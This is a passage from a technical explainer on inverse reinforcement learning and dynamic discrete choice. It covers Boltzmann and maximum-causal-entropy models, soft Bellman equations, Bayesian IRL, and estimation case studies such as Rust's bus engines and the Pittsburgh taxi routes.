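"Causal" means that the entropy of each action depends only on what the person knows when taking it. An earlier version, from 2008, maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which works when every action has a certain outcome. Gleave and Toyer show that extending its formula to chance events makes people look as if they seek risk. The extended formula weights each trajectory by its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its reward. For the walker at θ = 15, the weights are 0.8 × e⁻¹ for crossing the ice safely, 0.2 × e⁻¹⁶ for falling and e⁻³ for taking the long road. These weights give the short path a probability of 0.86, whereas the Boltzmann rule with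 Q-values gives 0.27. The extended formula works as if the walker could choose not to fall, so how bad a fall would be hardly affects the prediction.

Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of −log p when the person takes an action that the forecast gave probability p. Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among all forecasts, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest expected penalty in the worst case, when the person may behave in any way that fits the observed features. This gives a cautious observer a good reason to predict with the policy, but it isn't evidence that people follow it.

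Their helicopter simulation gives a practical reason to allow for noise. They generated five deliberately imperfect flights with a controller meant to hover, and inferred a cost function from them. A method that required the flights to be optimal under the inferred cost function produced a poor controller, because no such function existed. A controller optimised for the cost function inferred with maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the original flights.

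Some researchers interpret the entropy as part of what the person wants, a bonus for acting unpredictably. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. They point to a model by Matějka and McKay (2015) in which a person incurs a penalty for learning about the options before choosing, and entropy measures that penalty. This model also leads to softmax probabilities, but it covers only a single choice. Extending it to sequences of choices would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

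### The soft Bellman equation

In a sequence of choices, the randomness also affects the value of later states. Under the hidden-taste account, the walker doesn't yet know which tastes will apply at the next junction, so the value of that junction is the average of the largest total reward there. The probability that every total falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx) Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a))). This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted upwards, and its average is

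V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a))

Under the entropy account, the person maximises reward plus 1/β times the entropy of each choice. The best policy is the Boltzmann rule, for which log π(a | s) = βQ(s, a) − log Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)). Substituting this into the person's objective gives

Σ_a π(a | s)Q(s, a) + (1/β)H(π) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a))

The two values are identical. Putting this value in place of the maximum in the Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation:

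Q(s, a) = R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) (1/β) log Σ_{a′} exp(βQ(s′, a′))

The observer can solve this equation by value iteration as before, with the log-sum in place of the maximum. The updates still converge for γ < 1. As β grows, the log-sum approaches the maximum, and the equation approaches the ordinary Bellman equation.

For the walker with θ = 5 and β = 1, the average Q-value of the chosen route is −2.27 and the entropy is 0.58, so the junction is worth −1.69, which is 0.31 more than the better route's −2. If the walker has hidden tastes, the extra 0.31 is the benefit of being able to choose the route they prefer that day. If the walker likes variety, it is the entropy bonus minus the value lost by sometimes taking the worse route.

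The two accounts predict the same probabilities in every state, so we can't tell them apart from choices alone. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the walker, because the occasional trip over the ice is a good decision under one account and may be a mistake under the other.

### Hard and soft Q-values

Many methods apply the Boltzmann rule to ordinary Q-values, often called hard Q-values to distinguish them from soft ones. This models a person who may make a mistake now but expects to choose optimally from the next step on.

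The two kinds of Q-value are equal on the walker's original map because the junction is the only place with a choice. They differ if the long road forks after its first step into two branches, each two steps from home. With θ = 10, β = 1 and hard values, the fork is worth −2, the same as that point on the original road. Both Q-values at the junction are −3, and the short path has probability 1/2. With soft values, the fork is worth log(2e⁻²) = −2 + log 2, or about −1.31. This raises the long road's Q-value to about −2.31 and lowers the probability of the short path to 1/3.

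The choice between hard and soft values also changes an observer's estimate of θ. If the walker splits trips evenly between the short path and the long road on the forked map, the observer infers θ = 10 with hard values and θ = 6.5 with soft values.

Rawat and Rust prefer soft values, which they call internally consistent, and criticise hard values for label bias, a tendency to favour paths with fewer branches. In the example, hard values give the short path a probability of 1/2 and each branch 1/4, although all three paths have the same expected reward. Soft values give each path 1/3. Gleave and Toyer derive that, in undiscounted problems where outcomes are certain, soft values give each complete path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

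Which prediction is better depends on how the branches differ. If the walker will find out at the fork which branch is more pleasant that day, having the choice has some value, which soft values include. If the branches are the two pavements of one street, the choice is worth almost nothing, but soft values still add value for it.

A person who makes mistakes and knows it fits neither kind. Such a person would value a later state at the average Q-value of the actions they are likely to take there, which is lower than the best action's Q-value. Dragan's slides use this average for the human in a game between a human and a robot.

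| Value of a later state | Junction at θ = 5, β = 1 | P(short) on the forked map at θ = 10 | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Q-value (hard) | −2 | 1/2 | Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability for each possible reward; the flow chart in Dragan's slides |
| Average Q-value | −2.27 | 1/2 | The human–robot game in Dragan's slides |
| Log-sum (soft) | −1.69 | 1/3 | Maximum causal entropy IRL; dynamic discrete choice |

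### Other kinds of evidence

People reveal what they want in other ways than by acting in an MDP. Jeon and colleagues treat many of these as choices too. The observer specifies a set C of options that the person could have chosen, and a function ψ that translates each option c into the behaviour it leads to. With r_θ for the total reward of that behaviour, the rule becomes

P(c | θ, C) = exp(βr_θ(ψ(c))) / Σ_{c′∈C} exp(βr_θ(ψ(c′)))

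The simplest case is a comparison, in which the person sees two options and picks the better one. The formula then has the same shape as the walker's:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r_θ(1) − r_θ(2)]))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. AI developers use it to train reward models for language models. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the developers train a neural network to score answers so that the recorded picks are probable under the model. With β = 1, if one answer scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability that a rater picks it is 73 per cent.

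The options are less obvious when the person gives a correction. When someone pushes a moving robot arm, Jeon and colleagues count every push the person could have given as an option, and translate each one into a smoothly bent version of the arm's planned path. Dragan's slides use only two options, the corrected motion and the original one. With the larger set, a gentle push is evidence against the person wanting a big change of path, because they could have pushed harder. With two options, the same push shows only that the corrected motion is probably better than the original.

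Switching a robot off is a choice between letting it carry on and having it stay where it is for the remaining time:

P(off) = exp(βr_θ(stay)) / [exp(βr_θ(stay)) + exp(βr_θ(carry on))]

If the robot's plan is 2 worse than standing still, a person with β = 1 switches it off with probability 0.88. A robot that has been switched off can therefore infer that its plan was probably bad, and a robot left running also gets a little evidence about its plan.

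The same method applies to instructions. A robot that stays put has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay put would probably have told it to. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the observer multiplies their probabilities. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, and that comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. Those simulations treated each choice as exactly optimal, so they don't show how the ranking would change if people's choices were noisy.

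### When the observer assumes the wrong options

An observer knows the options in a comparison but has to guess them in other settings. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when the guess is wrong in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, an observer would wrongly infer that a walker dreads falling if the walker took the long path only because they had never heard of the short one.

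Simulated people demonstrated routes through four grid worlds containing lava. Each person gave the best option in their own set, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming they had a different set. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the right options, so a negative figure means the error helped. Each class has 24 cases, and "best route" means the best in either set.

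| Robot's assumed options | Did the person have the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| A subset of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| A superset of the person's | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| A superset of the person's | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In such cases, the person's best available route can be the worst of the routes the robot considers. One simulated person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considered was shorter and had even less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys.

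A more realistic error was also harmful. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, but the robot assumed that the person had also considered one route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. Including that extra route produced a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. But there is no reason to expect real errors to be symmetrical. People overlook options in systematic ways, and Freedman and colleagues say that random sets are unrealistic.

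They suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set, because this makes the disastrous class less likely. But in the peanut example, the robot assumes too many options. A set that contains all of the person's options usually includes something worse than the person's choice, which limits the damage, but not when the person saw only one option. A large set also makes it rarer for the person to do something outside the set, and seeing that happen is the easiest way to tell that the set is wrong.

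### Near-duplicate options

Even with the right options, the Boltzmann rule can predict badly when some of them are nearly identical. At θ = 10 the walker takes the short path half the time. If the observer lists the long road's left and right pavements as separate options, the predicted probability of the short path drops to a third, although nothing about the walk has changed.

The cause is a property called Luce's choice axiom, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. The ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on those two options, so a new option takes probability from all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The model draws a separate hidden taste ε for each pavement, even though whatever makes the road attractive today applies to both.

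Robots face this problem constantly, because any path through space has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each option's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ̄) dξ̄

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is its features, and s is a similarity score that is highest for trajectories with identical features and decreases as the distance between their features grows. If the pavements have identical features and zero similarity to the short path, each pavement's weight halves and the short path's probability returns to 1/2.

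They tested this on 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between two equally long routes, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had the same two routes plus two more on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, and the new model predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent.

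That result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the new model's, though the second group had only 37 people, too few to show that the new model is accurate. People also preferred one of the three right-hand routes to the others, which neither model predicted.

Crowding affects inference as well as prediction. If a demonstration has many near-copies, the Boltzmann rule gives it a low probability under every reward that favours it, so the observer learns too little from it. The observer learns too much from a demonstration with few near-copies. Bobu and colleagues found that each model inferred rewards better when the simulated people followed that model.

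They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The observer can't list every possible path for the arm, so its estimate of a person's reward depends on which paths it samples. In a task where the arm had to keep the mug away from a laptop, the new model's estimates from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample than the Boltzmann rule's when each sample had 10 to 100 paths. With 300 or more paths, the two models were equally consistent. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. Since nobody knew the participants' true rewards, the experiment can't show which model's estimates were more accurate.

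## Inferring reward parameters from observed choices

Each value of θ gives a probability for every action, so an observer can compare values of θ by how probable they make the recorded choices. The earliest IRL algorithms instead assumed that the person always chose optimally, and searched for rewards under which every observed action was the best one available.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

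In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start from a complete policy π that names one action in each state, with a reward that depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for π to be optimal. The action π(s) must have the highest Q-value in its state. The reward for being in s is the same whatever the person does next, so it cancels, and only the value of where each action leads matters:

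Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a

For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards, V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R, as in policy iteration. Substituting this gives

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, T_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and T_a holds those for taking action a in every state. Every row is a linear inequality, so linear programming can search among the rewards that satisfy all of them.

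If a walker always takes the long road, −3 must be at least −1 − 0.2θ, so any θ of 10 or more fits. Ng and Russell choose among such rewards by maximising the gap in value between the policy's action and the next-best one, summed over all states. They also cap the rewards and subtract a penalty for large ones from this sum.

The walker's margin, 0.2θ − 2, grows without limit as θ increases, so the cap and the penalty determine the answer. With a cap of 50 and no penalty, the method returns θ = 50. A penalty of less than 0.2 per unit of θ leaves the answer at 50, and a larger one moves it straight to 10, although the walker's behaviour is the same in every case.

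Noisy behaviour causes a different problem. After a single trip over the ice, the only θ that still fits is 10, where the margin is zero. Rawat and Rust describe a refinement by Ratliff and colleagues (2006), who required larger margins over alternatives that differ more from what the expert did. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that margin methods still work poorly when no reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They say this happens often, because people make mistakes and models omit things people respond to.

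In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) look for a policy with the same average feature totals as the expert's, without trying to recover the expert's exact reward. Such a policy earns the same reward as the expert's, whatever the weights on those features are.

But many policies can have the same totals, and some are absurd. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on all but one trip and driving in circles on that one. Maximum entropy excludes this solution by spreading the miles and bridges over many trips.

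### The likelihood and the two loops

The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(D | θ) = P(s₀) × Π_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

If the observer already knows the dynamics, only the policy π_θ depends on θ. The other factors are the same for every θ, so the observer can drop them. What remains is the likelihood:

L(θ) = Π_t π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The estimate of θ therefore depends on which route the walker chose and not on whether they fell on the one icy trip, since the fall was a matter of luck. The product also treats choices as independent once the state is known, so any habits have to be part of the state.

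A product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately, so observers work with its logarithm. Under the Boltzmann rule this is

ℓ(θ) = Σ_t [ βQ_θ(s_t, a_t) − log Σ_b exp(βQ_θ(s_t, b)) ]

A value of θ scores well if the actions the person took have high Q-values compared with the actions they passed over. Finding the best θ takes two loops, one inside the other:

1. Propose a value of θ.
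2. Run the planner to get Q_θ. This is the inner loop, which repeats the Bellman update until the values settle.
3. Apply the choice rule and add up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions.
4. Adjust θ to raise the total, and go back to step 2. Stop when no adjustment helps.

Economists call this the nested fixed point algorithm, because the Q-values that solve the Bellman equation are a fixed point of its update. For large problems, researchers use estimators that don't rerun the planner for every θ.

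### The estimate for the walker

With β = 1, the walker takes the short path with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 0.2θ))). The record has one short trip and three long ones, so L(θ) = p(1 − p)³.

| θ | P(short) | Likelihood of the four choices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.081 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.017 |

Suppose the observer knows that θ is either 5 or 15 and considers the two values equally likely before seeing the record. The record is 7.4 times as probable at θ = 15 as at θ = 5, so the probability of θ = 15 rises from 0.5 to 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.014) = 0.88.

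If θ can be any number, the likelihood is highest where the predicted share of short trips equals the observed share of one in four. Solving 2 − 0.2θ = log(1/3) gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, θ = 15.5. This estimate depends on the assumed β, and with β = 2 it would be 12.7.

The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak shows how precise the estimate is. Here the curvature is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.03, and the standard error is 1/√0.03, or about 5.8. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 27. Whether crossing the ice is a mistake for this walker depends on whether θ is above 10, so four trips are too few to tell. With 400 trips in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.58.

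If the walker had taken the long road all four times, there would be no maximum-likelihood estimate, because the likelihood would keep rising with θ. The observer would need a reason beyond these choices to doubt that the walker minds a fall as much as a million steps.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A prior can supply that reason. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep all the possible rewards and calculate a probability for each one:

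P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × L(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to θ before seeing any choices, and P(θ | D) is the posterior. The posterior of 0.88 above assumes an even prior. An observer who initially gave θ = 15 a probability of only 0.1 would give it a probability of 0.45 after the same four trips.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different tasks. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the range of possible rewards. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits tasks where most states hardly matter. If a few states are goals and the rest are worth little, they suggest a prior that favours the two ends of the range. They also prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so the penalty on large rewards in the margin method amounts to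 a prior.

With two candidate values, the observer can calculate the posterior directly. With a separate reward for each of 1,000 states, there are far too many combinations to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves around a grid of possible rewards and is designed to visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability:

1. Start from a random reward and find its optimal policy by policy iteration.
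2. Pick a neighbouring reward on the grid at random.
3. Work out the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, run policy iteration again from the current policy.
4. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, move to it. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old.
5. Record the current reward and go back to step 2.

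On a grid with only θ = 5 and θ = 15, the sampler always moves from 5 to 15 but moves back only 13.5 per cent of the time. In the long run it spends 88 per cent of its steps at 15, which matches the direct calculation. Step 3 avoids a lot of planning, because a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy the same or nearly the same.

Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1 cancels. The denominators of the Boltzmann rule don't cancel, because they change with the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir's formulas include them in the constant. Dropping them would reverse the answer for the walker, giving θ = 15 a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.88. The score would then depend only on the sum of the chosen routes' Q-values, which is −11 at θ = 5 and −13 at θ = 15. The long road is worth −3 at both values, so the three trips along it would no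 longer count as evidence.

An observer who needs a single estimate can use the posterior mean, which has the smallest expected squared error. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is best for the mean reward also has the highest expected value over the posterior, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. The walker's posterior mean is 13.8, so a guide choosing a route for the walker should take the long road.

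"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on random simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Some of the simulated experts had learned a nearly optimal policy by trial and error, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies, even though the method assumed a uniform prior and the true rewards were drawn from a normal distribution.

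PolicyWalk provably needs only about N² steps for N states, but the proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Ramachandran and Amir argue that this is harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. But if β stays the same, smaller rewards mean more random choices, so the proof covers only cases where the demonstrations are weak evidence. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that needs much less computation per step and can follow the gradient of the posterior, and reports that it scales better than PolicyWalk.

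### The gradient: observed minus predicted feature totals

PolicyWalk uses hard Q-values. With soft ones, the search for the maximum-likelihood θ has a simple rule for which way to move. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_kφ_k. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation with respect to one weight θ_i gives

∂V(s)/∂θ_i = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∂Q(s, a)/∂θ_i

∂Q(s, a)/∂θ_i = φ_i(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) ∂V(s′)/∂θ_i

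The same pair of equations defines the expected total of feature i for someone who follows π_θ. Write F_i(s, a) for that total after taking action a in state s, and F_i(s) for the total before the person has chosen. Then ∂Q/∂θ_i = F_i(s, a), and the slope of the log-likelihood is

∂ℓ/∂θ_i = β Σ_t [ F_i(s_t, a_t) − F_i(s_t) ]

Each choice contributes the difference it made to the expected total. If outcomes are certain and γ = 1, then F_i(s_t, a_t) = φ_i(s_t, a_t) + F_i(s_{t+1}). The F_i(s_{t+1}) in each term cancels against the next term, and almost everything disappears:

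∂ℓ/∂θ_i = β × (observed total of feature i − predicted total of feature i)

When outcomes are uncertain, the cancellation holds on average. If γ is below 1, the observer must also weight the log-probability of the choice at time t by γᵗ for the cancellation to hold.

If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the observer should raise the reward for motorways. The slope of the log-likelihood is zero when every predicted feature total matches the observed one. Rawat and Rust explain that maximum causal entropy gives the same weights as maximum likelihood because it imposes this match as a constraint.

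The maximum causal entropy algorithm of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey repeats three steps. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights and gives the policy π_θ. A forward pass then works out how often someone following that policy would be in each state. It starts from the recorded starting points, D₀, and moves ahead one step at a time:

D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a D_t(s) π_θ(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

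The algorithm multiplies these frequencies by the action probabilities and features, then adds up the results over time to get the predicted totals. It then changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the observed and predicted totals.

Start the walker's estimate at θ = 10. The two routes are equally good there, so the model predicts two short trips out of four, with 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 expected falls. The record has one short trip, with 0.2 expected falls. The weight on a fall is −θ, which flips the sign, so the slope in θ is predicted minus observed:

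0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

With a step size of 10, θ moves from 10 to 12, and the likelihood of the record rises from 0.063 to 0.086. At θ = 12 the model predicts 0.32 falls, so the next step is smaller and takes θ to 13.2. In Newton's method, the step is the slope divided by the curvature, and the curvature at θ = 10 is 0.04. The first step takes θ to 15, and the second brings it within 0.02 of the answer.

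The observed total in this calculation is the expected number of falls on the routes the walker took. The method would fail if it used the number of actual falls instead. If the walker didn't fall, the model would have to predict no falls, which requires an infinite θ. If the walker fell once, the model would have to predict one fall in four trips, but even four trips over the ice produce only 0.8 falls on average. Larger samples reduce this problem. Ziebart and colleagues note that removing the effect of chance from the observed totals makes better use of limited data.

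Soft Q-values also make the search more reliable. When outcomes are certain, the log-likelihood has no merely local maxima, so an uphill search with suitable steps ends at the best value. Ziebart and colleagues warn that with hard Q-values the search can get stuck at a merely local maximum.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust used the two loops in his 1987 study of Harold Zurcher's engine replacements. Zurcher supplied monthly records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. The engines he replaced had run from about 80,000 to almost 390,000 miles, so he wasn't following a fixed mileage limit.

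Rust fitted the model to 8,156 monthly decisions about the 104 newest buses. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher could either keep the engine and pay a running cost that rose with mileage, or pay to replace it and return the mileage to zero. The running cost included upkeep, breakdowns and Zurcher's view of how much goodwill a breakdown would lose. Rust had no separate data on these, so he estimated only their sum.

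He first estimated the dynamics by counting how many mileage bands a bus moved up in a month. He then ran the nested loops to estimate the reward parameters, and re-estimated everything together, which hardly changed the results. For a dataset of roughly 16,000 bus-months, each evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives took about four minutes on an IBM PC, including one minute of planning.

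Rust compared a forward-looking Zurcher, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, with one who considers only the current month's costs. The table gives costs in units of the model's hidden tastes, with β set to 1. The rise in running cost is in thousandths of a unit per 5,000 miles.

| Buses | Discount factor | Replacement cost | Rise in running cost | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1983 models | 0.9999 | 11.7 | 4.8 | −2,708.4 |
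| 1979–1983 models | 0 | 8.3 | 109.9 | −2,710.7 |
| 1975 models | 0.9999 | 10.1 | 2.3 | −3,304.2 |
| 1975 models | 0 | 7.6 | 71.5 | −3,306.0 |

The inferred reward depends heavily on the discount factor. If Zurcher ignores the future, only a steep rise in this month's costs can explain why he ever buys an engine. The estimated rise is then 23 to 31 times as large as when he plans ahead, yet the two models fit almost equally well.

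The forward-looking version fits better, with p-values against the short-sighted one of 0.029 for the newer buses, 0.053 for the older ones and 0.0004 for all of them pooled. The pooled figure is the least trustworthy, because Rust's tests reject treating all the buses alike. But if each group has its own costs and both share a discount factor, combining the two log-likelihood gaps gives a p-value of about 0.004, which is still strong evidence. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found a small error in how the original program coded mileage in months with a replacement. Correcting it left the p-values almost unchanged.

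We can convert the forward-looking estimates into dollars because Zurcher also told Rust that a replacement cost $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for the older ones. At 200,000 miles, a newer bus costs about $156 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, and an older bus about $68 more. This difference could explain why, in the raw data, Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines about 58,000 miles sooner, even though replacing them cost more.

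### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers took the fastest route, according to a commercial route planner, on only 35 per cent of 2,517 trips. To find out what drivers care about besides time, they put GPS loggers in the taxis of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for about three months and recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues modelled the city as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and fitted one set of costs to all the drivers. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Each model predicted the route from the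 trip's start and end points.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule with hard Q-values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

(Rawat and Rust describe the last result as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, but the 78.8 per cent is the average share of a trip's distance.)

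Maximum entropy was only slightly better than hard Q-values at picking a route, but it typically gave the route a driver took nearly three times the probability that hard Q-values did. The risk-seeking bias of the 2008 method doesn't arise here because transitions in this road network are deterministic.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same team added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate cost for each road segment, and trained the model on 80 per cent of the trips. At 55,725 junctions with a real choice, the model predicted the next turn correctly 93.2 per cent of the time. The best method that copied past behaviour, using the last few road segments, was correct 86.2 per cent of the time.

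Telling a copying method the destination made it worse. With the map divided into a grid of four million possible destination cells, accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent, because few past trips had passed the same junction on the way to the same cell. The IRL model used the same road costs for every destination, so each trip taught it something about all the others. (In the simulated road crossings and highway driving that Kim and colleagues studied, by contrast, copying was more accurate.)

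Ziebart and colleagues also used the model to predict a taxi's destination partway through a trip. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination given the route so far is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a driver heading there would take that route. On 1,881 test trips, the average error was 6.7 km after a tenth of the trip and 3.3 km after nine-tenths. A competing system based on the assumption that drivers take efficient routes had average errors of 7.7 and 3.7 km at the same points.

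### Whether people infer goals this way

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether human observers reason like inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. In three experiments, participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes. In the first, the mazes had three marked goals, and participants rated at various points along the figure's path how likely it was to be heading for each one.

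The researchers compared the ratings with models that treat the figure as a planner with a Boltzmann choice rule and infer its goal by Bayes' rule. The models had different priors over goals. One assumed a single fixed goal, one allowed the goal to change along the way, and one allowed the figure to visit an intermediate goal first.

When a figure turns round, an observer who assumes a fixed goal infers something different from one who assumes the goal can change. Suppose a corridor has goal A at one end and goal B at the other, both equally likely at first. A step away from a goal wastes two steps, so with β = 1 a figure moves towards its goal with probability 0.88. After two steps towards A, an observer who assumes a fixed goal gives A a probability of 0.98. If the figure then takes one step back, that observer still gives A a probability of 0.88. An observer who thinks the goal has a one-in-four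 chance of switching between steps gives B a probability of 0.74.

In the first experiment, participants quickly revised their ratings when a figure changed direction, and the changing-goal model fitted these ratings best, with a correlation above 0.9. In another experiment, with paths that detoured through an intermediate point, the model with intermediate goals did best. People therefore seem to adapt their assumptions about goals to the situation. The figures were animations with no goals of their own, so the experiments could test how people interpret behaviour but not whether their interpretations are correct.

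## Fitting rewards when the planning problem is too large to solve exactly

Rust could rerun the planner for every trial value of θ because the bus model had only 90 states. With 90,000 states, each round of policy iteration would take about a billion times as many operations. For problems of this size, researchers estimate part of the planner's output from the recorded behaviour or plan approximately.

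### Estimating the policy first

A person's choices already reflect whatever planning the person did. Rawat and Rust explain how Hotz and Miller used this fact in 1993. The observer first estimates a policy π̂(a | s) directly from the data, for example by counting how often the person took each action in each state. The observer then asks what each action is worth to someone who will follow π̂ from the next step on. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the answer is

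Q_θ(s, a) = θ₁F₁(s, a) + … + θ_kF_k(s, a) + G(s, a)

F_i is the expected total of feature i, as in the gradient of the likelihood, and G is the value of the randomness in later choices (hidden tastes or an entropy bonus, depending on the account). Both solve linear equations:

F_i(s, a) = φ_i(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) Σ_{a′} π̂(a′ | s′) F_i(s′, a′)

G(s, a) = γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) Σ_{a′} π̂(a′ | s′) [G(s′, a′) − (1/β) log π̂(a′ | s′)]

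Neither equation contains θ, so the observer needs to solve the k + 1 linear systems only once. Substituting the resulting Q_θ into the Boltzmann rule reduces estimating θ to an ordinary logistic regression.

On the forked map, suppose β = 1 and the walker splits trips evenly between the short path and the long road, with the long trips divided evenly between the two branches. G for the long road is then log 2, so its Q-value is −3 + 0.69 = −2.31. The short path has the same Q-value when θ = 6.5, and planning with soft values also gives θ = 6.5.

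The weakness is noise in π̂. If the record has only four trips, two of them on the long road, there is an even chance that both took the same branch. If they did, the estimated G would be 0, and the estimate of θ would jump to 10. The nested loops would still give 6.5, because they calculate the branch probabilities from the model. Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed a remedy in 2002. The observer uses the estimated θ to compute a new policy, replaces π̂ with it and repeats the estimation. Rawat and Rust report that if this process converges, it gives the same estimate as the nested loops but takes fewer rounds of planning.

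Hotz and Miller's method still needs a dynamics model, a list of all the states, and enough data to estimate the policy in each one. Adusumilli and Eckardt's 2025 estimator relaxes these requirements by approximating F and G with combinations of chosen functions, fitted to recorded transitions. It then adjusts the equation for θ so that small errors in F and G have little effect on the estimate of θ.

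Oğuz and Bray (2026) instead remove the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation in a dual form. According to Rawat and Rust, Oğuz and Bray report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold and allow neural-network rewards. Such comparisons depend on how well the slower method was programmed. In 2012 Su and Judd reported that their constrained-optimisation method was much faster than the nested loops, but they ran the nested loops using value iteration with a discount factor close to 1. When the nested loops used policy iteration instead, the two methods took roughly the same time.

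### Updating the reward while the policy is still learning

Robots usually have continuous states, so the observer can't list them. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, represents the reward with a neural network and trains a policy alongside it. The gradient still compares the demonstrations with the behaviour that the current reward predicts, but the method estimates the predicted part from sampled trajectories:

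1. Run the current policy and record some trajectories.
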